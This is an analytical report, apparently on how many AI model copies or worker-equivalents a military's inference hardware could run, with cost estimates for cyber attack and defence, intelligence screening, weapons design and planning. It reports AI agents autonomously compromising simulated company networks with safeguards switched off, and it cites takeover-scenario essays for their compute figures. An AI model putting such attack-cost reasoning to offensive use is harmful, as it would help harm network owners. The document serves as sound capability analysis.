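Kimi K2.6 was already behind the frontier when Epoch AI chose it, scoring about as well as the best model of August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI infers from the prices that GPT-5.5 is considerably larger. Kimi K3 is a better guide to the frontier of 2026, because Quilici and colleagues put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5. By the estimates above, 1,000 racks running a model of that size on agent work would produce 0.1 to 0.2 trillion tokens a day, compared with 0.9 trillion for Kimi K2.6.

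The figure of 20 billion tokens a second can't be extended proportionally to the rest of the world's chips. The other 60 percent includes many older chips, some of which can hardly run the newest models. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, a GB300 processes 11,814 tokens a second at a speed of 107 tokens a second per user, while an H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, processes 70. That is a ratio of 169 to 1. Counting the chips in H100e gives a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, because H100e compares only arithmetic speed.

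Part of the gap comes from neglected software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that nobody has written the specialised code Kimi K3 needs on the older chips, though those chips ran an earlier large model, DeepSeek R1, well for years after engineers had tuned it. The gap is smaller for DeepSeek V4 Pro but still wide. Wccftech, a technology news site, reports Nvidia's figures of 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200. Nvidia also found that the GB300 did up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3.

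A defence ministry that is given a company's older chips could hold 10 percent of the national stock, measured in H100e, but much less than 10 percent of the capacity to run the best models. It could still use the chips for smaller models, which may be good enough for translation or sorting. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index from November 2026 that compares chips by memory and the links between them as well as by arithmetic. Such an index should eventually work better than H100e for military estimates.

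A ministry would also need skilled engineers. In Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, better serving software alone roughly tripled the output per chip on 24 GB200 chips handling agent sessions with about 200,000 tokens of context. A government that took over a data center without its staff might immediately lose that gain.

### Fast answers and spare capacity

The high totals all depend on large batches, which slow the output to each user. Epoch AI assumes that a user will accept 35 tokens a second. That is plenty for a model that works through intercepts overnight, but an agent defending a network against an attack in progress may have to take dozens of steps in sequence and would need faster output.

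A chip produces fewer tokens in total when it serves each user faster. On GB200 racks, SemiAnalysis measured 6,234 tokens a second per chip for Kimi K3 when each user received 30 a second, and 1,247 when each received 150. Serving each user five times as fast therefore cut total output by four fifths. The decline was steeper for the smaller Kimi K2 models on short requests, where SemiAnalysis measured 8,980 tokens a second per chip at 64 per user and 733 at 141. Output fell twelvefold while the speed per user little more than doubled. Newer hardware eases this trade-off. Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt on its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as on the GB300 rack when both served DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user.

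Crises also bring sudden peaks in demand, and to meet them an operator has to leave some capacity free on ordinary days. There is little evidence on how much. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, assumes that commercial services use only half of their capacity for this reason. At half capacity, 1,000 racks with short inputs would produce about 17 trillion tokens a day instead of 35 trillion.

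A military that holds chips in reserve for a crisis could recover much of the lost output by giving them low-priority work, such as rereading old archives, and pausing it for as long as the crisis lasts. Commercial customers could also use the chips if their contracts let the military interrupt them at short notice.

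## How many copies those tokens amount to

With inputs of 128,000 tokens each, a thousand GB200 racks running Kimi K2.6 write about 0.9 trillion tokens a day. A planner can express this output as copies or as workers, and the two numbers can differ widely. The number of copies running at once is the total speed divided by the speed of each. If each rack writes 10,000 tokens a second and each copy 35, the thousand racks run about 286,000 copies. A worker-equivalent is the amount of output that matches one person's working day, on tasks the model can do:

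**worker-equivalents = tokens written per day ÷ tokens that match one working day**

A copy that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. That equals the daily work of nearly four people if matching a day of human work takes 0.8 million tokens, but less than half of one person's if it takes 8 million.

### Reusing the training compute

The earliest estimates didn't count tokens at all. They started from the chips that trained the model, on the reasoning that their owner could use them afterwards to run it:

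**copy-years = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)**

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky applied this method to a hypothetical model with human-level abilities. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years, so the computing used in training could instead run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. The assumed 10¹⁴ operations a second was a tenth of the central estimate in the study Karnofsky drew on. With the central estimate and the same training run, the result would be 30 million copies.

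Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for GPT-4. Training it took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies hardware capable of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, this hardware could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. He expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation of models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, assumed that the cost per token would stay flat while the clusters grew, and arrived at perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the clusters of about 2027 to run millions of copies of a powerful model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

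These results depend heavily on how much training each model gets for its size. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as running the model on one, so the computing used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens could run it on about 90 trillion, whatever its size. At 240,000 tokens a day and 250 working days a year, that comes to 1.5 million years of human work. Karnofsky's figure is so much higher because it assumes far more training for each weight. Generating text also uses chips less efficiently than training does, which lowers the real number.

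Forecasters also disagree about which chips to count. A developer may want its training cluster for the next model, and it usually has other chips as well. Some think the training cluster soon becomes irrelevant, because a company whose model could do any remote job would earn enough from each chip to outbid every other cloud customer, and because people everywhere would run the weights if they leaked. Others answer that long contracts tie up many chips, that customers need time to change what they buy, and that a government worried about theft would keep the model off machines it doesn't control. The second group's case is probably stronger for armed forces, at least in the first months, because secrecy rules exclude most of the chips a company could rent.

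### Dividing by the brain

Another method compares hardware with an estimate of the human brain's computing power, often put at 10¹⁵ operations a second:

**copies = operations per second available ÷ operations per second of one brain**

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. That is a little over 10²⁰ a second, or the equivalent of roughly 100,000 human brains at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The chips can run 24 hours a day, so counting in eight-hour shifts would triple the figure. Using Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ for the brain would multiply it by ten.

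A more basic problem with the method is that a language model may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Thinking at 380 words a minute is equivalent to about 8.4 tokens a second. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain would use about 120 trillion operations per token, 200 to 1,200 times as many as GPT-5. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the brain's activity goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. The method may still be useful for hypothetical future systems that nobody can test, but there is better evidence for existing models.

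### Tokens in a working day

Epoch AI's main estimate for OpenAI compares token counts, and it estimated the company's daily tokens in two ways. The first used press reports suggesting that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, to run models. Dividing their 10²⁵ operations a day by the operations per token gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The second used the number of messages ChatGPT sent, which was probably about 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens each, those messages come to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for customers who reach the models through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

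The number of tokens that match a working day is harder to estimate. One approach uses the speed of human thought. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubts is true in general. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, but it needs many more on other tasks.

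The other approach compares the tokens a model uses on a task with the time a person takes to do it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, has a collection of mostly software tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, an hour's work cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

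The task-based figure is the more useful of the two because it comes from completed tasks. Those were software tasks, though, and an intelligence assessment could need a very different number of tokens.

Epoch AI combined both approaches to get a median estimate of 7 million worker-equivalents for OpenAI, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom, and the brain method's estimate of 100,000 is below the interval.

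The estimate is now more than a year old. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, well above the 1.1 million used in the calculation. Li found that the world's capacity for agent work rose 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's capacity grew as fast, and each day of work still took the same number of tokens, the 7 million would have become about 32 million by late 2026.

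The closest thing to an update is Li and Bye's estimate, which covers the whole world rather than one company. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, they put the number of agents that memory shipped through 2027 could run at once at 33 to 171 million on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Li and Bye think these agents could easily log more hours than all American knowledge workers do today. Their figure counts running copies, but some of the chips don't exist yet, and slow data center construction could delay the use of the rest.

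01.me estimated a much lower number, 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes that each worker writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, or 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, which is well within the task-based range. This worldwide count is slightly below Epoch AI's count for a single company some months earlier, and neither is obviously wrong.

### What a thousand racks could do

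Dividing the token output of 1,000 GB200 racks in the same way gives the number of worker-equivalents. The first three rows below are for Kimi K2.6, and the last uses measurements of the larger Kimi K3 on recorded agent sessions.

| Work | Tokens written per day | Workers, at 8 million tokens a day each | Workers, at 0.8 million | Workers, at 240,000 (thinking speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs of 8,000 tokens | 35 trillion | 4.3 million | 43 million | 144 million |
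| Inputs of 25,000 tokens | 10 trillion | 1.3 million | 13 million | 43 million |
| Inputs of 128,000 tokens | 0.9 trillion | 110,000 | 1.1 million | 3.6 million |
| Agent sessions, Kimi K3 | 0.1–0.2 trillion | 13,000–25,000 | 125,000–250,000 | 400,000–800,000 |

On the task-based measure, the racks do the work of about 4 to 43 million people with short inputs and 0.1 to 1.1 million with long ones. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million for OpenAI offers a rough check. The racks have the computing power of 180,000 H100e, three eighths of what OpenAI was thought to use for running models, which scales the estimate down to 2.6 million. This falls between the ranges for short and long inputs, as expected for a service that handled both. Scaling down the brain method's estimate in the same way gives about 40,000.

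Input length affects the estimate most. Going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens cuts the number of workers by a factor of 40. The number of tokens per working day comes next. It varies tenfold on the task-based measure alone and 33-fold if thinking speed is included. Replacing Kimi K2.6 with a model the size of Kimi K3 cuts the number of workers by another factor of four to nine. A 10 percent error in the number of racks changes the estimate by only 10 percent. A ministry that wanted a better estimate would learn more from running a model on a few hundred of its own tasks than from counting chips more carefully.

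The top row probably overstates what the hardware can do for most military work. METR's tasks are meant for agents, so the task-based figures fit the lower rows better. Short inputs suit jobs such as translating messages one at a time, but there is little reason to expect an hour of that work to take a million tokens.

*AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* puts a working day at far more tokens, 40 million to 1.3 billion, apparently counting those a model reads as well as those it writes. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the thousand racks read and write about 110 trillion tokens a day. At the paper's rates, that is equivalent to 85,000 to 2.8 million workers. This is close to the range in the third row, so much of the apparent disagreement is about which tokens to count.

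A billion dollars a year would rent about 250 of these racks. With Kimi K2.6 and long inputs, they would do the work of 27,000 to 270,000 people, and with a model the size of Kimi K3, about 3,000 to 60,000. Either would be a large addition to an intelligence service, but far fewer than the millions of workers in the estimates for whole companies.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its computing figures come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Dean expects the leading company to be running about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed at the end of 2027, using only 6 percent of its compute. The detailed table in the same work gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 40 percent of the output of those million copies.

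Those 600,000 copies would generate 22 trillion tokens a day, not much more than Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025. By the task-based measure, they would equal about 3 to 28 million workers. The scenario's dramatic results come mainly from the quality of the tokens, because Dean assumes a model far better at research than any human. Even the 6 percent amounts to about 1 million H100e, which would cost about $22 billion a year to rent at $2.50 an hour.

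This is a forecast, and Dean calls parts of it a best guess. Its assumptions about hardware in 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with later estimates:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | over 50 million sold and around 40 million running, by extrapolation |
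| Leading company, 2025 average | 1 million H100e | OpenAI grew from about 0.4–0.5 million to 1.74 million during the year |
| Leading company, 2026 average | 4 million H100e | about 3.4 million, if OpenAI grew 3.4-fold as Dean expected |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2026 | $30–40 billion | Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate near $40 billion |

The forecast has held up well, though for the world total it was if anything too low. Dean assumed the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, but Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's spending figure for Anthropic is a rate reached late in the year, so the total for 2026 will be lower. The figure of 3.4 million for OpenAI is an extrapolation, and nobody has yet published a measurement.

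The forecast's speeds of 230 to 430 tokens a second also look less unusual than they did. In May 2026 Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a silicon wafer, reported serving Kimi K2.6 at close to 1,000 tokens a second. But Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion weights for each token, while Dean's models take as much compute to run as one that uses 2 to 10 trillion.

Even if the scenario's hardware assumptions are good, the rest of it may be wrong. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. If the chips arrive on time but human-level AI is late, the leading company will have the capacity to run a million copies of a less useful model.

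### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

An operator can use the same chips to run many copies slowly or a few copies fast. Dean works through both extremes for a model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 chips of a projected type, each with the computing power of 100 H100s.

To run as many copies as possible, the operator puts a full set of weights on every chip. The weights take up 5 of each chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. After a reserve for other purposes, about 11 terabytes remain for the caches, enough for 440 requests of 20,000 tokens each. The 1,000 chips then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.

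To make each copy fast, the operator spreads one set of weights over ten chips, which together can read it ten times as quickly, and serves only ten requests at a time with it. That leaves 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

Measurements on existing hardware show a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives results for GB200 racks on short requests:

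| Speed for each user, tokens per second | Requests served at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1,203 | $0.06 |
| 103 | about 167 | $0.33 |
| 141 | about 27 | $0.70 |

Whether the extra speed is worth having fewer copies depends on how far a job can be split up. Suppose an agency wants to translate an archive, which requires writing a trillion tokens, and it can translate each document separately. Dean's 440,000 slow copies would finish in 14 hours, while the 1,000 fast ones would need more than eight days.

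Suppose a staff needs a plan for moving forces through a damaged port. The work takes a billion tokens, and 10 million of them (1 percent) must be generated in sequence because each step depends on the one before. The slow copies would take about 62 hours to generate that sequence, and adding more copies would not shorten it. They would spend less than a minute on the rest. The fast copies would finish the whole job in a little over two hours.

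A count of worker-equivalents measures total output, so it ranks the slow arrangement about 15 times higher in both cases. That ranking would badly mislead a commander who needed the plan by the evening. The count also makes claims about copies running at 50 times human speed hard to interpret. One such copy produces as much as 50 people, but it is worth more than them on a long chain of dependent steps, where people would have to wait for one another. On a pile of separate documents, it is worth no more than 50 slow copies, which would be much cheaper to run.

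A military with both kinds of work would have to divide its chips between them or switch from one arrangement to the other as needs changed, so it could not count on the full totals in the table for a thousand racks.

### Work the model cannot do

Epoch AI warns that its figure of 7 million worker-equivalents does not mean OpenAI could do 7 million people's jobs. The number of tokens per working day comes from tasks the model can complete. For a task it can't complete, there is no token count to divide by, and extra chips help only if longer thinking lets the model complete it.

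Nearly every real job includes some such tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real work, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it would expect of an employee. Physical testing also limits design work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* judged that the pace of physical experiments would probably hold back progress from automating research on chips, robotics and medicine. A weapons laboratory with a hundred thousand copies working on an engine part would still have to wait for the part to be tested.

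The share of a job that the model can do also limits how many copies an organisation can use. Suppose a model can do 80 percent of an intelligence analyst's work, and people must do the rest. If 1,000 analysts spent all their time on the remaining 20 percent, they could complete five times as much work as before. The model would then be doing the work of 4,000 analysts, and the agency could not use more copies until it hired more people.

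On the task-based measure, with long inputs, Kimi K2.6 could supply 4,000 workers from 4 to 37 racks. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need 16 to 320 racks. A large defence ministry could afford most of this range. As long as people have to do a fifth of the work, a modest allocation might therefore be enough, and a bigger one would add little.

If a better model could do 95 percent of the job, the same 1,000 analysts could use 19,000 worker-equivalents, nearly five times as many as at 80 percent. At 99 percent they could use 99,000. Each improvement lets an agency use more chips, so a chip shortage that hardly mattered at 80 percent could become the main limit on its work.

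## How much computing each kind of military work needs

The amount of computing a military can use well depends on how many tokens each task takes, how many tasks are worth doing, and when something other than chips starts to limit the work. These differ so much between cyber operations, intelligence, weapons design and planning that a single total would mean little. Their needs can be compared by the cost of renting the computing. At $2.50 an hour for each H100e, a GB200 rack costs about $4 million a year.

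### More tokens for a better answer

The number of tokens per task is partly a choice. With more tokens, a model can try several approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes, so it often solves problems it would otherwise get wrong. Researchers call this inference-time scaling.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the effect in cyber tests together with Irregular, a security firm. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. A curve through those two points has the form:

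**success rate in percent = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)**

On this curve, each additional 25 percentage points of success takes 25 times as many tokens. A success rate of 55 percent needs 1.25 billion tokens, and 80 percent needs 31 billion, though nobody has shown that the curve continues that far. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices a run of 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that price, one attempt would cost $1.70 at the smallest budget, $43 at 50 million tokens and about $27,000 at 31 billion.

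AISI also reports the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token limit for each attempt rises, this cost falls at first, because very short attempts almost never work, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An operator who can try again freely should therefore stop each attempt near the limit where the cost per success is lowest and start over. This doesn't work for every problem, since about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit went up from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

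Outside cyber, the benefit varies a great deal. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests. They also compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens:

| Test | Budget raised from and to | Gain, percentage points | Success with one long run | Success with ten short runs |
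|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50% | 78% |

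The budgets for the two software tests were already large, which partly explains the small gains. By contrast, all ten models that AISI tested on a set of 71 short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

The last column counts ten short runs as a success if any of them is right, which is useful only if someone can tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and only 9 when it didn't. Military tasks differ in the same way. An attacker knows at once whether an intrusion has worked, and an engineer knows after a test, but an intelligence chief with ten conflicting assessments may not learn for years which one was right.

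Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. Three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, although that test had only twelve problems.

With inference-time scaling, a few hard problems can occupy a large stock of chips. Suppose a problem needs a thousand times as many tokens as AISI's illustration for any given chance of success, so that an 80 percent chance takes 31 trillion tokens. A GB300 rack running Kimi K3 in agent sessions reads and writes about 73 billion tokens a day, so the problem would occupy a rack for about 430 days. Solving a hundred such problems within a week would need some 6,000 racks, an eighth of all the Blackwell racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Each problem would also have to be divisible among about 13,000 copies of the model working in parallel.

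### Cyber operations

The best evidence on the cost of an attack comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest test so far, with stronger security than earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

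The models achieved these results under favourable conditions. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

If OpenAI charges at least what its computing costs, the $168 run used no more than 67 hours of one H100e, equivalent to four or five H100s for the length of the run. A single rack could handle about 65 such runs a day. Attempts on 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000, while 100,000 would cost about $17 million and occupy four racks for a year.

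Real targets will cost more to enter, but even if each took a hundred times as much computing, 1,000 networks would cost only $17 million. The number of networks worth entering would probably limit a state long before its supply of chips did.

The price has also fallen quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small and weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500, against $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert working 14 hours. At AISI's estimate of roughly 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. Eight months later a better model beat a harder network for $168. No plausible increase in the number of chips would have cut the cost per success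 as much, which is strong evidence that the capability date matters most in cyber.

#### What runs out before compute

More copies help less once somebody is defending the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several simulated networks, some of them built for military training. Without defenders, the attackers succeeded in 41 to 100 percent of cases. Adding AI defenders cut this to between 0 and 55 percent.

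A failed attempt can also alert the target, which may then close the way in to later attempts. AISI's earlier ranges imposed no penalty for setting off an alarm, so their cost per success doesn't account for this risk. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at evading detection (52 percent success versus 51 percent). It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If the model cannot get into such a target, running more copies would mainly set off more alarms.

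Human approval sets another limit. A government will want lawyers, diplomats and intelligence officers to review any operation that could expose its methods or start a wider conflict. If it had 50 review teams, each clearing one target a week for 50 weeks a year, they would approve 2,500 targets a year. At $168 per target, the computing would cost $420,000. Doubling the number of reviewers would then raise the number of operations far more than doubling the number of chips.

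Events outside the laboratory are consistent with this. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. In September Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise. The agency said attackers were combining widely available software with "cheap, capable open models" and exploiting only familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

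A chip shortage probably doesn't explain the delay, since these models cost so little to run. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved tasks for $0.28 each, while the same tasks cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier with similar skill on short tasks. However, the attacks that victims report may be weak evidence about intelligence services, because those services try hardest to stay hidden.

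Defence uses far more computing than attack, because a defender has to be ready whenever an attacker chooses to strike. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the best defensive strategies protected everything the attackers were after for as little as $1.31 a session. If one session covers an hour, guarding a network costs about $11,500 a year. Guarding 100,000 networks would cost $1.15 billion a year and require roughly 290 racks, about 70 times the cost of attacking each network once. A defender could save most of this by using simple software to watch for unusual activity and starting the model only after an alert, at the risk of starting it too late.

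### Intelligence

The amount of computing that intelligence work needs grows with the amount of material an agency collects, which can be enormous. A hypothetical agency might intercept 10 billion messages a day, averaging 500 tokens each, and want a model to read every message and give a brief verdict on it.

The agency can put 16 messages, or 8,000 tokens, into each request and ask for 1,000 tokens of output. A GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 could handle about 400 such requests a second if well tuned, or 100 at the speed engineers had demonstrated by spring 2026. Each rack would therefore screen 140 to 550 million messages a day, and the agency would need 18 to 72 racks. Many large states could afford this.

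A model that briefly judges each message on its own will miss most of what an analyst would notice. A remark about a delayed delivery, for example, may seem innocent to anyone who doesn't remember what the same person wrote last month. If the model reads each message alongside 128,000 tokens of earlier material, a rack can handle only about 10 messages a second, or 864,000 a day, before any speedup from caching the earlier material. Studying all 10 billion messages each day would take about 11,600 racks and cost $46 billion a year.

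#### Filtering first

The obvious answer is to screen everything and study only what looks promising:

**racks needed = messages per day × (1 ÷ messages screened per rack + share passed on ÷ messages studied per rack)**

If the screening passes on 1 percent of the messages, studying that 1 percent takes 116 racks. Screening takes another 18 to 72, so the total is between 134 and 188 racks, compared with 11,600 for studying every message.

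The filter can also be a much cheaper model than the one that studies the messages it selects. AISI's run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek V4 Pro read everything and passed 1 percent to Opus, the total would be about 2.4 percent of the cost of using Opus throughout, a 42-fold saving. AISI's prices come from agent sessions, where much of the input repeats and costs less, so both the prices and the ratio between them would differ somewhat for fresh messages.

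Filtering saves computing, but nobody will ever study the important messages that the filter rejects. Suppose 10,000 of the day's 10 billion messages matter, and the filter catches 90 percent of them when it passes on 1 percent of all messages and 99 percent when it passes on 10 percent. The looser setting finds 900 more important messages a day but needs about 1,040 more racks. These would cost an extra $4.2 billion a year, or about $13,000 for each additional important message found.

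An agency that expects one of those messages to reveal an attack might consider this worthwhile. With even more chips, it could loosen the filter further, search old archives again or have several copies check each conclusion. Each additional rack helps less, but there is no clear point at which the benefit disappears.

#### Errors and readers

False alarms eventually limit what the agency can do with its findings. With the filter at 1 percent, the second model studies 100 million messages a day. If it wrongly flags only one in a thousand, it produces 100,000 false alarms, which somebody has to sort from the 9,000 messages that matter. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Further rounds of checking can reduce such errors, but they use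 still more tokens.

The people who act on intelligence findings can read only a few pages each morning. An agency could find a hundred times as much and still tell the president about only five things. The extra work then helps mainly by making it more likely that those are the right five, or by supplying thousands of lower-level users who each care about one port or one regiment.

Analyzing imagery probably needs less computing for a similar benefit. Software that finds vehicles or aircraft in satellite pictures does one narrow task, so its models can be far smaller than a general language model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now receive them within minutes with possible targets already marked, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Computing needs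 rise sharply if a language model then has to explain what a group of vehicles is doing, because it must compare the picture with earlier ones and with written reports.

### Design

Designing a weapon involves reasoning, simulation, physical testing and manufacture. Copies of a language model can speed up the reasoning by searching the literature, proposing shapes and materials, writing software and checking drawings for mistakes. They can also prepare simulations and interpret the results. But simulating the airflow around a missile requires additional computing, often on machines built for greater numerical precision than language models need. Physical tests still take as long as before.

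How much time the copies can save depends on the share of the programme that consists of reasoning:

**new duration = old duration × (1 − reasoning share + reasoning share ÷ speed-up)**

For example, a programme might take ten years, with 40 percent of the time spent on reasoning. If copies make the reasoning ten times as fast, the programme takes 6.4 years. If they make the reasoning a thousand times as fast, the programme takes just over six years. The first tenfold speedup saves 3.6 years, and the next hundredfold speedup saves less than five months.

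The first step needs a substantial but affordable amount of computing. If 10,000 weapons engineers each spent $300 a day, the limit reported for some Apple engineers, they would spend $750 million over 250 working days. That would buy each engineer five million output tokens a day, or 50 billion a day in total. Generating that many would take about 60 racks running Kimi K2.6 with long inputs, or 250 to 500 racks running a model the size of Kimi K3.

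Additional copies can still improve a design when they no longer speed it up. An engineering team that can build and test only one engine part this month would like to choose the best of many proposals. If the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve, statistics gives the expected quality of the best one, measured in standard deviations above the average:

| Proposals | Expected quality of the best one |
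|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Going from 10 to 100 proposals adds 1.0 and takes 90 more attempts, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 0.6 and takes 9,000 more. These figures also hold only if the team can tell which proposal is best before building any. If its simulations are poor, the top-ranked proposal may simply be the one that benefits most from their errors.

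Software for weapons is different because a computer can test a drone's navigation code thousands of times in simulated flight, which gives the AI copies quick feedback. Longer runs on each programming task may add little, as the SWE-Bench Pro result suggests, but a modern weapon involves a very large number of such tasks, so the total computing could still be large. The limit on speed would come later, when the code has to work in a real aircraft and an official has to certify it.

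### Planning

A headquarters needs far fewer tokens than an intelligence agency, but it needs them within hours. Suppose a staff wants to compare 50 ways of moving forces to a threatened coast. It considers 20 enemy responses to each and assigns five copies of an AI model to every combination, to work on transport, fuel, ammunition, weather and law. The staff would need to run 5,000 copies at once.

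A GB300 rack can run about 216 agent sessions of a model the size of Kimi K3, so 5,000 copies need 23 racks. The same number of copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro would need three or four. At $2.50 an hour for each H100e, six hours of planning on the 23 racks costs about $63,000. Keeping them free all year in case a crisis begins would cost the headquarters $92 million. Ten headquarters would need 230 racks on standby, nearly as many as $1 billion a year would rent.

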